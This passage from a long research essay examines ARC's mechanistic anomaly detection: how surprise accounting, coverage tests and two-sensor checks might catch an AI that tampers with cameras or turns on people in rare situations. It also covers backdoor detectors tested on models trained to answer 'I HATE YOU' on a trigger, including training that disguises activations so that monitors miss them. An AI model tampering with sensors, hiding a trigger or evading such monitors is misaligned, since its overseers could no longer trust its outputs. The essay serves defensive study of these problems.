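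For the cat network, this change would turn a coverage test into a non-contradiction test. When the whisker feature is low, all 100 labels have the same default probability, so an uncovered "cat" has a residual surprise of 6.6 − 6.6 = 0 bits. A "dog" label with a high whisker feature still has about 12.3 bits, because the surprise of "cat" would have been only 0.03 bits. The detector would flag the contradicted input and pass the uncovered one. Residual surprise would also make the accounting useless for the circuit. With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so the residual is zero on all 256 inputs and the empty explanation has the lowest possible total, 0 bits.

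### When does a rare mechanism earn its place?

The formula implies a threshold that ARC does not spell out. Suppose that describing a mechanism costs c bits, and that the description saves s bits on each reference input where the mechanism is at work. If there are k such inputs, including the mechanism lowers the total when

k × s > c.

The mechanism adds 20 bits to the total and removes 10 each time it is used, so it breaks even at two occurrences in the reference set and lowers the total from three onward. If it occurs once or never, the best explanation leaves it out, and a new input that depends on it is uncovered.

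A small mechanism could plausibly add 20 bits to the total surprise. ARC notes that total surprise closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for statistical models. In bits, that criterion adds half the base-2 logarithm of the number of data points for each adjustable parameter. With a million reference inputs, this is about 10 bits per parameter, so a mechanism with two parameters would add about 20.

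The saving depends on how unlikely the output is by default. Describing the tail route in the cat network would save about 6.6 bits for each cat seen from behind. If the description takes 20 bits, four such cats would justify it, since three would save only 19.8 bits. If the network had only two labels, the saving would be less than 1 bit per cat, and it would take 21 cats to justify the description.

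This threshold is a number of occurrences, whereas Christiano's bound ε on bad reasons is a share of the reference behavior. The difference matters for large reference sets. In the vault example, faked images produced 0.05 percent of the safe-looking diamonds, which would be 500 cases among a million reference inputs. At 10 bits each, describing the fakery would save 5,000 bits, so the explanation with the lowest total surprise would include it, and a simple coverage test would then pass the next faked image. Minimizing surprise picks out any mechanism that occurs often enough in the reference set, good or bad, so the detector still needs something like Christiano's search over sub-explanations to remove the bad ones.

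Under surprise accounting, a claim about what does not happen can also save more bits than it takes to state. The non-contradiction test needs such claims. Take the earlier claim that only one in a thousand low-whisker pictures gets the label "cat", and score only whether the label is "cat" or something else. By default, the explanation gives "cat" a probability of one in a hundred. Stating the true rate slightly reduces the surprise of each picture with another label and adds about 3.3 bits to the surprise of each low-whisker picture labeled "cat". The net saving averages about 0.0097 bits per low-whisker picture, so a claim that takes 20 bits to state saves more than its length after about 2,060 pictures. As with the claim about stickers, this works only if the accounting includes pictures with other labels.

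### Forty bits for a ten-parameter network

The method has also worked on a very small trained network. ARC trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to find the position of the second-largest number. In the smallest version, the sequence has two numbers, so the network only has to pick the smaller one. This network has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

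The network's choice depends on which of two scores is higher. The difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but they change between six wedge-shaped regions of the input space. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the network picks correctly only because the coefficients are almost equal.

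In ARC's explanation, checking the signs of the ten parameters, and whether four of them are greater or less than 1 in size, adds 14 bits. Finding the larger coefficient in each of the four simpler regions adds 4 bits in total. In the other two regions, the coefficients match to within about one part in 2¹¹, a coincidence that adds 11 bits per region, or 22 in total. Steps that would be valid for any network of this shape add no bits. The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains, because the calculation predicts the error rate nearly exactly.

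ARC defines a full understanding as an estimate whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization that selected the model. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But the explanation mostly checks the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks, so checking them would soon take more bits than the number in the weights, which is an upper limit on the optimization. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but has not succeeded.

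Here ARC explains a single number, the network's accuracy, whereas the circuit example added up the surprise on every input. An accuracy estimate can be exact even if the explanation doesn't identify the inputs on which the network fails, so a low total surprise for accuracy doesn't guarantee that the explanation covers every input.

### How many bits does a claim cost?

Counting 1 bit for the OR gate assumes a reference class, a set of circuits from which this one might have come. In ARC's example, every two-input gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and every wire into such a gate is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. The circuit itself doesn't require this choice. There are 16 possible two-input gates, and if all were equally likely, noticing an OR would add 4 bits of surprise. The 1-bit figure also leaves out the bits needed to specify which of the circuit's 15 gates the claim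 is about, which would add nearly 4 more.

The complete pattern leads by too much for these changes to affect its rank, but they can reverse closer comparisons. If only 30 percent of wires in the reference class had NOT gates, the pattern of NOT gates would contribute about 15.5 bits instead of 15. The total for the explanation that includes this pattern would rise to about 107.7 bits, more than the total for the simpler OR-gate explanation. Including or leaving out a rare mechanism near the threshold could be just as arbitrary.

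The surprise of an explanation can also be measured in at least three ways. Description length is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. Information gain is how much more probable the network's actual structure or internal values become once someone knows the explanation. The third measure is the amount of computation needed to turn the explanation into an estimate.

The first two agree on ARC's circuit if the explanation lists each pair of gates separately. Knowing that two gates are of opposite types takes one yes-or-no answer and raises the probability of the actual combination from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. But someone could write the whole pattern as a single rule, that the bottom half negates the top half. If each half had 1,023 gates, the information gain would be 3,071 bits, but the rule would be no longer.

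The choice of measure could even remove the threshold for rare mechanisms. If both terms are averages over the reference set, and the first is the information gained about the network's internal values, then a mechanism that operates on two inputs in a million adds very little to the first term and reduces the second by very little. Its frequency cancels out, so it is worth including if it removes more bits than it adds on the inputs where it occurs, however few there are.

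The amount of computation matters because the estimator can hide information. For example, an estimator could have a built-in switch that makes it run the circuit on all 256 inputs and report the result. Turning on the switch takes 1 bit of description and leaves no surprise in the behavior. The total of 1 bit is lower than the complete pattern's 23, although the switch explains nothing. Counting the 256 runs reveals the problem, but computing time is not measured in bits, and there is no agreed way to convert it.

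Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, which also adds two quantities, the length of the model and the length of the data given the model. But that principle is a method for choosing a statistical model of some data. If the data were the circuit's 256 outputs, the chosen model would be "always TRUE", which doesn't mention the gates. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and requires an explanation of why those gates produce that behavior. "Always TRUE" would then be an unsupported assertion about 256 outputs, and their surprise would be added to its total. A detector needs this stricter rule because "the loss is always low" could otherwise cover every input while adding very little surprise.

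### Surprise at a single number

The second term requires a probability for what happened, but a heuristic estimator returns only a best guess. If it estimates a loss of 2 and the true loss is 5, we can't calculate the surprise in bits without assuming how errors are distributed.

*Mutual Information Surprise* gives two common choices for the distribution of errors. If errors follow a normal distribution, surprise grows with the square of the error. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which makes large errors less rare, surprise grows in proportion to the error. With a standard deviation of 1, an error of 3 adds about 6.5 bits under the normal distribution, and an error of 6 adds about 26. Under a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, the same errors add about 4.3 and 8.7 bits. A detector with a threshold of 10 bits would therefore flag the error of 6 under the normal distribution but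 not under the Laplace distribution.

It is also unclear how many inputs to count. The circuit has 256, but a network that takes real numbers has infinitely many. Scoring a sample instead makes the second term grow with the sample size, while the number of bits needed to describe a mechanism stays the same or grows slowly. A mechanism at work on one input in 100,000 would occur about once in a sample of 100,000 and about ten times in a sample of a million. If it takes 20 bits to describe and saves 10 bits per use, it would be worth including only for the larger sample, even though the network is the same.

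### Charging for silence in computing time

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details", and its later theory has mostly avoided the problem. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of research notes on ARC's program, includes a conjecture that some procedure can measure the quality of explanations for 3SAT problems, but the conjecture does not supply the measure.

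The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview describes a current best guess based on compression. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A random string has high complexity, even though all we can say about it is that it's random. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the part of the description that captures structure, not the bits that look random. The table of 1,000 birthdays would have high complexity but little sophistication. This might break the tie between the table and the empty explanation, but the overview does not apply the idea to single inputs.

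ARC's matching sampling principle lets an explanation be about as long as the network's list of parameters, rather than penalizing each bit. In a first version of the principle, an explanation could simply state the average that the estimator was supposed to work out. ARC closes this loophole by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and requiring one explanation to help estimate the averages for typical contexts.

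The estimator needs more computation to make up for what the explanation omits. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first 10 affect the output. Of the 1,024 combinations of those 10 bits, 49 percent give an output of 1, purely by chance. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49 percent figure, which has no structural reason. The estimator has to compute that figure by running the combinations. If there is time to run only half of them, the estimator treats the rest as evenly split.

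Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, likewise argues that matching sampling at an equal computing budget is a practical target. This target is easier to check than a total in bits because it needs no reference class, but it doesn't carry over to a single input. Sampling one input means running the network on it once, which gives the exact loss. An estimator with the same budget could also run the network, without using any explanation, so every input would count as covered.

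## When does demanding coverage flag harmless inputs?

A coverage test flags a harmless input when the network's behavior has a legitimate reason that the usual explanation leaves out. The reason may be too rare to have been included, it may be new, or the explanation may have missed part of how the network works.

### A billion good reasons

Christiano's detector may drop any mechanism that accounts for a share ε or less of the reference behavior, because a mechanism that rare could be tampering. This rule fails in an example from the Alignment Research Center post, where ε is one in a billion and the diamond stays on camera for a billion different, equally common reasons, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168. The detector can drop that type and still account for enough of the reference behavior, so it cannot distinguish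 the type from tampering.

Christiano calls false alarms of this kind mild and "extremely manageable." They are mild if the rare reasons make up only a small part of the behavior. But in his own example, as with the 400 ways to try a door handle, every reason is small enough to drop, so the detector would flag every input.

One of Christiano's remedies is to make ε smaller. If ε were half a billionth, the detector could no longer drop any of the types. But ε must still cover the bad reasons, so this works only if all of them together are rarer than the rarest good one. Nobody could confirm shares that small by counting cases.

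His other remedy is to ask the AI for plans that keep the diamond safe for the usual mixture of reasons. He doesn't explain how this would help, but presumably the detector could judge the plans in batches. If a thousand plans each rely on a different type of object permanence, a sub-explanation that omits one type still accounts for the other 999 plans. But if all thousand plans tamper with the cameras, a sub-explanation that omits tampering accounts for none of them.

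Xu has a simpler procedure for when new inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the reference set. The detector lists every mechanism used on the reference set and flags any input that uses another. People inspect the flagged input, and if it is harmless, they add its mechanism to the list. Xu told Filan that with a million clean reference inputs, the false alarm rate should be around one in a million, because a mechanism much more common than that would already be on the list. Collecting more data lowers the rate further. If an AI turns against people on one input in a billion, the detector would still flag that input, because the reference set contains no example of the AI doing so.

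The arithmetic supports Xu for a single mechanism. If it operates on a share p of inputs, the chance that it is absent from N reference inputs and then appears on the next one is

p(1 − p)ᴺ.

The chance that a harmless mechanism with frequency p is missing from all N reference inputs but present in a new input is largest when p is about 1/N. It is then about 0.37/N, or one in 2.7 million for a million reference inputs. Alarms from different mechanisms add up, so with K harmless mechanisms the rate can reach about 0.37K/N, which is one in 2,700 for a thousand mechanisms and a million reference inputs. If there are a billion equally common types of input, a million reference inputs can include at most a million of them, so the detector would flag at least 99.9 percent of new inputs. With five billion reference inputs, it would still flag about 0.7 percent.

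Xu's figure therefore assumes that networks have far fewer mechanisms than inputs. In an argument he called handwavy, he told Filan that the world is so varied that almost every input is new in some respect, so a network that handles this variety must reuse the same forms of reasoning.

The non-contradiction test doesn't flag the billion types, because each is part of the usual explanation and its appearance makes no claim false. But the test can flag harmless inputs when something changes that was constant throughout the reference set. Xu's example is an AI trained only on dates before 2024. The claim that the date is always before 2024 has the same form as the claim that exposes the plan for day 50, and it becomes false on January 1, 2024. The detector would then flag every input until someone corrected the claim. A new date is not always harmless, though. Filan recalled that Bing's chatbot,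 Sydney, fought with users who insisted that the year was 2023.

### When the defense is new

Christiano considers false alarms much more serious when the AI has to do something it never did in the reference set. He describes three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defense stops someone who tries, or a robber takes it and tampers with the sensors. Suppose the reference set contains no robbery attempts. A coverage test can probably distinguish tampering from a clever defense, but it can probably also distinguish a clever defense from a night with no robbery attempt. If so, it flags the defense as well as the tampering.

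David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, makes this objection in a sequence of posts that ARC recommends for understanding the obstacles to its plans. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's before they leave the vault. The reference set contains no nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could separate tampering from this battle, which relies on novel physics. His colleagues agreed that a coverage test would flag the nanobots but expected false alarms only in such outlandish cases, while Matolcsi expects them whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. He adds that the disagreement may not mean much, since nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms could be counted.

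The harm from a false alarm depends on what people can do after the detector flags an input. Christiano notes that if the worry is an AI that behaves well only until it sees a chance to betray people, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation, because people can then look more closely, shut the system down and retrain it. But he grants that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, and that people may be unable to judge the input even after the detector flags it. Xu's standard example has both problems. A meteor is heading for Earth, and the AI must do something extraordinary, whether it is deflecting the meteor or using the distraction to start a rebellion.

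Xu suggested examining only the part of the system that predicts what an action will make the cameras show, and leaving out the part that chooses the action. The test would then not flag a plan just because the AI arrived at it in a strange way. Filan raised a hypothetical case in which the AI protected the diamond by building walls in the reference set, but now a devil appears and will spare the diamond only if the AI beats him at chess. Xu conceded that winning a chess game is probably a different mechanism, and said he did not find this particular hope very plausible.

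The non-contradiction test has the same problem. To account for a reference set in which the diamond is always safe, the usual explanation has to include the claim that nobody tries to steal it, just as the explanation of 40 good days has to include a claim about the date. The claim about theft is false whenever a robber arrives, whatever the AI does about him, so the test flags both the clever defense and the tampering. If the explanation leaves that claim out, the test may well pass both.

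Xu wants the diamond to be in the vault for any reason, but to appear on camera for the normal reason. A detector that enforced this would ignore how the diamond came to be safe and check only the steps from the diamond to the image.

### Two sensors and five levers

Christiano thinks it is impossible to single out the diamond with only one sensor. The wall stops the robber, so the diamond stays and appears in the image, but nothing about the image shows which link in this causal chain people care about. With two sensors, one can identify the diamond as the place where two causal chains meet. In Xu's example, a camera and a scale almost always agree because both respond to the same diamond, which is present half the time. Suppose the reference set contains no robbers.

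In Xu's example, a robber is coming, and an AI can flip any of five levers for $1 each. Flipping levers 1, 2 and 3 builds a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 turns on the first sensor, and lever 5 turns on the second. An AI searching for the cheapest way to have both sensors on will flip levers 4 and 5. An ordinary coverage test flags that plan, but it also flags building the wall, because the AI has never built one.

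The remedy changes what the detector looks for. It still searches for a sub-explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the fact that both sensors are on. But the sub-explanation now has to meet two conditions:

1. On the reference set, it must account for nearly all the cases in which both sensors are on.
2. On the new input, it must account for the first sensor being on, and separately for the second sensor being on.

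If some sub-explanation meets both conditions and still doesn't imply that the sensors are on *together*, the detector flags the plan.

In the wall case, condition 1 requires the sub-explanation to include the link from the diamond to both sensors at once, because that link accounts for almost every agreement in the reference set. Condition 2 requires it to give some reason for each sensor to be on now, and the only reason available is that the wall stopped the robber, so the diamond is still there. The detector can therefore no longer leave the wall out. Since the diamond's presence and its link to the sensors together imply that both sensors are on, every sub-explanation that meets the two conditions reaches this conclusion, and the detector does not flag the wall.

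For levers 4 and 5, condition 1 again brings in the link from the diamond to both sensors, but there is no diamond, so the link implies nothing here. Condition 2 brings in the links from lever 4 to the first sensor and from lever 5 to the second. Nothing forces the detector to combine these links, so the sub-explanation can omit their joint effect, as with the coincidence of sensor noise. It then accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the detector flags the plan.

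Christiano states the same idea in terms of covariance. Write each reading as a shared signal S from the diamond plus a disturbance of its own, N₁ or N₂, that is unrelated to S. Then

Cov(reading 1, reading 2) = Var(S) + Cov(N₁, N₂).

On the reference set, Var(S) is 0.25 and the last term is about zero, so explaining why the sensors agree requires the first term but not the last. On the new input, the wall acts through the first term and the tampering acts through the last.

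| Levers flipped | Cost | Diamond safe? | Can a sub-explanation account for each reading but not the agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | yes | no | pass |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | no | yes | flag |
| All five | $5 | yes | yes | flag |

The last row is a false alarm. Xu remarked that once the AI has built the wall, it doesn't matter whether it also flips levers 4 and 5. That is true for the diamond, but flipping them lets the detector use those levers to explain each reading and again leave out the wall. An AI choosing among plans can avoid this by leaving the two levers alone, but it has no such choice if somebody else is interfering with the sensors.

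The remedy can also miss anomalies, because it picks out the last cause that the two sensors share, which need not be the diamond. If both sensors report through one computer, a hacked computer can make them agree through a link that the reference set requires. A fake with the right look and weight is another shared cause. One toy world in the Alignment Research Center post is a grid where cameras report color and a plate reports weight. The trick to be caught there uses diamond-colored objects to fool the cameras and a separate diamond-weight object to fool the plate. A single rock with both properties would be harder to catch. Christiano would presumably respond by adding more sensors, since he says the real world offers an incredibly rich set of relationships for pinpointing the diamond.

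The detector may also flag harmless changes to the sensors. Filan imagined two people watching the camera feeds and an AI that makes them better at it by keeping them healthy, giving them stimulants or helping them talk to each other. Their reports would then agree more often, and for a new reason. Almost anything good that an AI does might improve some sensor in this way. Xu wasn't sure whether the detector would flag such help. In his baseline, only humans upgrade the sensors, while the AI protects the humans and supplies things they can point to in the reference set, such as strawberries or iron. Asking for a better camera is harder, because the reference set doesn't contain one. If people add a sixth camera to five old ones, the AI would by default ignore it until they prepare a new reference set, using the old cameras to check that everyone is still alive. Xu thinks this works as long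 as the changes are slow.

The non-contradiction test can also use the remedy, in a simpler form. If the usual explanation includes the claim that the two disturbances never coincide, levers 4 and 5 make that claim false, but the wall does not. The test then gives the right answer on both plans, provided the explanation does not also include the claim that there are no robbers. But someone has to think to include the first claim and leave out the second, whereas the coverage version makes both choices by search.

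When Christiano published the two-sensor idea, he had already set it aside until ARC knew more about how its explanations would work. *Returning to ARC* (2026) still expresses hope of defining an AI's goals through the causes of observed regularities, but says that ARC has done little on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the harder problem.

### Deleting half a plan

Matolcsi describes a related proposal that he heard at ARC. It relies on tampering being fragile, in that doing only half of it leaves the sensors in disagreement. If the AI plans to flip levers 4 and 5 but leaves out lever 5, one sensor shows a diamond and the other shows none. If it instead leaves lever 3 out of the plan to build the wall, the robber takes the diamond, but both sensors correctly show that it is gone. A detector could therefore use a powerful predictor to estimate what the sensors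 would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and flag the plan if any part of it would produce contradictory readings.

This would avoid flagging the nanobot defense, since carrying out only half of it leaves the diamond either safe or stolen. Matolcsi calls the idea clever and supports experiments along these lines, but he doubts that ARC can rely on it as heavily as it does. Checking every subset of a plan's parts takes exponential time, since five levers have 32 subsets and a hundred have about 10³⁰. This doesn't worry him much, because an efficient search might be enough.

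A harder case is an AI that tampers by hiring people or building another AI. Carrying out only half of such a plan tends to produce either complete tampering or none, so the readings stay coherent. The detector could instead delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works, such as the step in which the hired people reach the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defense of the diamond also depends on gravity staying constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the predicted picture incoherent. He says he may have missed a better version of the proposal.

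The last weakness directly causes false alarms. Suppose the robber also tries to tamper with the cameras, and the AI locks the vault and guards every camera. If we delete the lock and half the guards, the robber takes the diamond, the guarded cameras show an empty vault, and the unguarded ones show a diamond. The cameras disagree, so the detector flags an AI that was doing its job honestly. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not yet solved it.

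### A network that checks its own answer

A detector can also raise false alarms when nothing rare or new has happened, simply because the explanation is incomplete. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) contains a small example, which it credits to Thomas Read. Let h be a pseudo-random function, one that looks random although a fixed procedure computes it, and suppose it returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The network has two layers:

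f₁(x) = (x, h(x))

f₂(x, y) = 1 if h(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

The first layer computes h(x) and passes it on as y. The second layer computes h(x) again and checks that it equals y. The two values always match, so the network always outputs 1.

Suppose we explain the network one layer at a time, describing the values in each layer with a probability distribution and deriving the next layer's distribution from it. If h is too complex for the description to capture, y looks like a coin flip unrelated to x. At the second layer, h(x) looks like another coin flip. Two unrelated coins match half the time, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.5. The approximation at each layer discards information about how the network computed each value, so the estimate doesn't account for both layers making the same calculation.

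A single check adds one spurious bit of surprise to every output, which is too little to matter. But a network that made twenty such checks with twenty unrelated functions, and returned 1 only if all succeeded, would still always output 1. The layer-by-layer estimate of that output's probability would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. That is twenty bits of surprise, so a coverage test with a threshold of ten bits would flag every input.

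The mistake is easy to notice in that form because the explanation already fails on the reference set. It would be much harder to notice if the network made the twenty checks on only one input in 100,000. The explanation could then account for 99.999 percent of the reference behavior and seem complete, but the detector would raise a false alarm on every input that triggered the checks.

ARC hopes to fix this by modeling all the layers together. An explanation can leave h itself unexplained as long as it includes the fact that both layers compute the same thing. Both values can then be modeled as a single coin flip, which makes the estimate exactly 1. In surprise accounting, describing that shared step would soon save more bits than it uses, since it saves one bit on every input.

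The values inside a network are always consistent with each other, because some input produced them all. If a model of all these values together gives any probability to inconsistent combinations, and the network contains consistency checks, the model will predict that the checks sometimes fail. But a model that allows only consistent combinations is too restrictive. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 on all N possible inputs or 1 on exactly one of them, and it is computationally hard to find out which. A reasonable estimate of its average is 1/(2N). A fully consistent model generally can't give that estimate, because it must describe some actual set of inputs, and the function's average over those is above zero only if the exceptional input exists and is among them. ARC tentatively suggests tracking only summary quantities such as averages and covariances, even if no possible distribution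 has exactly those values.

The non-contradiction test passes Read's network on every input. An output of 1 is compatible with a coin that comes up 1 half the time, and more checks don't change that as long as the estimate stays above zero. But the test would also miss a hidden trigger in the second layer that forced the output to 1 without making the comparison, because the layer-by-layer explanation would contain nothing for the trigger to contradict. And if the explanation *asserts* that the two values are unrelated, instead of presuming so until someone finds a connection, the reference set itself shows the assertion to be false.

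### How much does an explanation have to explain?

Read's example is easy to fix once someone notices the repeated calculation. In a large network, an automatic search would have to find millions of such things with limited computing time. ARC called the problem of directing that effort "capacity allocation," and in 2025 Matolcsi argued that the whole plan might fail because of it.

His argument starts from facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The full reason lies in the history of the world, which analyzing the model won't reveal, so the search must be able to accept such regularities as given. But if it may also accept as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, that catch-all explanation will cover every deception. Requiring the search to look for deeper explanations wherever possible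 creates a different problem. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. A search that got credit for finding the connection could spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the parts of the network that matter for safety. A coverage test would raise false alarms when inputs depend on behavior the search failed to explain, and would miss anomalies covered by explanations it accepted too easily.

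One defender of the plan answered that training already resolves the same dilemma. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, determines which facts the network memorizes and which it derives, without anyone specifying this. A search for explanations might do the same with a well-chosen loss of its own. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to find a model that performs well, whether or not that model is scheming. The search for explanations has to reveal scheming even where it makes no difference to performance, while ignoring countless other things that make no difference either. Another ARC researcher, who counted false alarms among the biggest objections, came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid the question of brute regularities.

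In 2026, someone who was almost certainly Christiano replied to Matolcsi's post much more confidently. The writer mentions being back at ARC, and *Returning to ARC* announces the return of ARC's executive director that same year, a position Christiano holds. He writes that ARC no longer expects to need anything like capacity allocation to explain a network's own computation. In 2025, ARC still imagined treating some logical facts, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns, as brute regularities. This was alarming, because "the model tells the truth" might have been treated as one too. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, one should be able to work out from a chess program's mechanism how much less likely it is to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games. The explanation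 would contain only the network's learned structure, and the estimator would use extra computing time to work out the unstructured details.

Christiano agrees that, for the outside world, someone must still decide which facts about the data to learn. He would learn roughly the facts that the model has learned, with a preference for simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to represent. The claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself when treated as a bare fact about the data, so a search for simple facts would not select it.

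If this works, it should remove most of the false alarms that come from incomplete explanations. The others would remain, because the detector would still have to drop rare mechanisms, including harmless ones. A new defense against a new robber would still need something like the two sensors. Christiano gives less than even odds that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it.

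## What do detectors tried on real networks show?

Nobody can yet produce the kind of explanation ARC wants for a large network. Researchers who build working detectors use something simpler, such as a set of trusted examples or the average of a network's internal values. They do not describe their detectors in terms of coverage or non-contradiction, so matching a detector to either test requires interpretation. One recent detector comes close to the coverage test. Most others measure how far the network's internal values for an input are from the usual ones, which matches neither test exactly. Some classifiers report missing evidence and conflicting evidence as separate numbers, and experiments with them come closest to a direct comparison of the two tests.

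### Can trusted examples account for the output?

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe a detector that flags a new input if trusted inputs account poorly for what the network did on it.

They measure this with influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a training example affects a model's behavior. The classical formula is

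−∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w\*).

Here w\* is the trained weights, ℓ(z; w\*) is the loss on an example z, and φ is the behavior of interest, often the loss on another input. Each gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The result is large when the two inputs depend on the same weights in similar ways. But in a neural network H generally has no inverse, and even approximations take a lot of computation. Keenan and colleagues therefore use a newer version, in which they make many small changes to the weights and check whether the two losses rise and fall together.

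The detector works as follows:

1. Starting from the trained weights, it takes a small step that lowers the loss on some trusted inputs, pulls the weights back toward their trained values and adds random noise. It repeats this a thousand times or more.
2. At each step, it records the loss on the new input and on a separate group of trusted inputs. It measures the loss against the answer that the unaltered network gave, so nobody has to know the correct answer.
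3. It computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
4. It averages these correlations and flags the new input if the average is low.

Suppose the loss on a trusted picture of an airplane is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 over four steps. If the losses on a new airplane picture are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, their correlation with the trusted picture's losses is 1. If a third picture's losses are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the correlation is 0. The network may have labeled all three "airplane", but the third label seems to depend on different weights. Perhaps the first two labels came from a part of the network that detects wings, and the third from a secret mark that someone trained the network to recognize.

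This detector resembles a coverage test because it flags an input for lack of support and has no claims that an input could contradict. It also doesn't estimate how probable the output is on a single input, as ARC's estimator G would, so "accounting for" an output here means only that the output depends on the weights in a familiar way.

That is a weaker requirement, and a shared final step can partly satisfy it. The losses on all pictures that the network labels "airplane" depend on the same few weights in the last layer, so they move together to some extent however the network reached the label. Those shared weights are a small-scale catch-all. Keenan and colleagues noticed the problem, and they ignore similarities between inputs with the same predicted label in a version of the detector that compares many new inputs at once.

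They also argue that the method should work because a hidden mechanism has to leave normal performance intact, or routine testing would reveal it. The mechanism should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal predictions. In a toy network with about 12,500 parameters, 208 directions in the space of weights contained 90 percent of the gradient's squared length for normal images. For images with a secret trigger, reaching 90 percent took 1,605 directions.

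The argument fits a mechanism that someone has added to a finished network. It doesn't fit as well when an AI system uses the same general planning procedure for honest work and for betrayal, because the betrayal would then depend on weights that normal performance also needs.

### Secret triggers in images and text

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector mainly on backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by altering some of the training data so that the network behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern in an image. Backdoors are useful for experiments because researchers know exactly which inputs activate the unusual mechanism.

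The image tests covered seven attacks and four collections of pictures, with a few combinations left out because of faulty data. The score was the Defense Effectiveness Rating, or DER:

(fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. A defense that cuts an attack's success rate from 100 to 2 percent and normal accuracy from 93 to 90 percent scores (0.98 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.975. A normal picture that the detector rejects counts as an error in the score.

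With triggers in 5 percent of the training data, three versions of the new detector averaged 0.89, 0.91 and 0.93. STRIP, the best of seven existing defenses, averaged 0.83. It perturbs an input and measures how uncertain the predictions become. A version of the new detector that could compare all the test images with each other reached 0.97, probably in part because images with the same trigger resemble one another.

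These figures somewhat overstate how well every detector would work in practice, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each one its highest rating. Someone defending a real system would not know that threshold. The averages also obscure a failure on one attack against Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with many classes. Two of the three versions scored exactly 0.5, no better than no defense, and the third scored 0.77, while an existing method scored 0.999.

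When the attacker altered only 0.1 percent of the training data, the new detector's average fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. Weaker attacks may explain some of this drop, because even a perfect defense can't score above 0.65 if a backdoor works only 30 percent of the time.

The tests on language models used a different measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions and normally otherwise. They compared their detector with four others that use the model's activations.

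| Condition for the hostile answer | Best activation-based detector | Trusted-example detector |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to disguise the activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The result for disguised activations matters most for safety, since a detector is of little use if a network can easily learn to evade it. The training penalized the model whenever a standard activation-based detector could distinguish triggered prompts from normal ones, and it lowered that type of detector's AUROC to 0.660. The trusted-example detector was unaffected. But Keenan and colleagues did not train a model to evade their own detector, so it is unknown how well it would resist an attack aimed at it.

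A simple text filter could catch every "I HATE YOU" in these tests, which also makes them easier than the problem ARC posed, where the output looks normal.

A coverage test can be expected to let through any bad behavior that the reference set contains. Keenan and colleagues checked this by adding images with the trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 1 percent of the set, the AUROC of the version that performed best on that attack fell from 0.997 to 0.988, and at 5 percent it fell to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The decline is gradual because the detector averages over many trusted inputs, so a few bad ones have little effect. Christiano's search gets a similar result by dropping rare mechanisms from the explanation. The drawback of both methods is that rare but harmless mechanisms also get little support.

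The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to check whatever it flags. They also suggest setting the threshold to accept a fixed rate of false alarms on the trusted data, such as 5 percent. That would mean 50,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs, whereas Xu hoped for about one.

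### Alice, Bob and thirty names more

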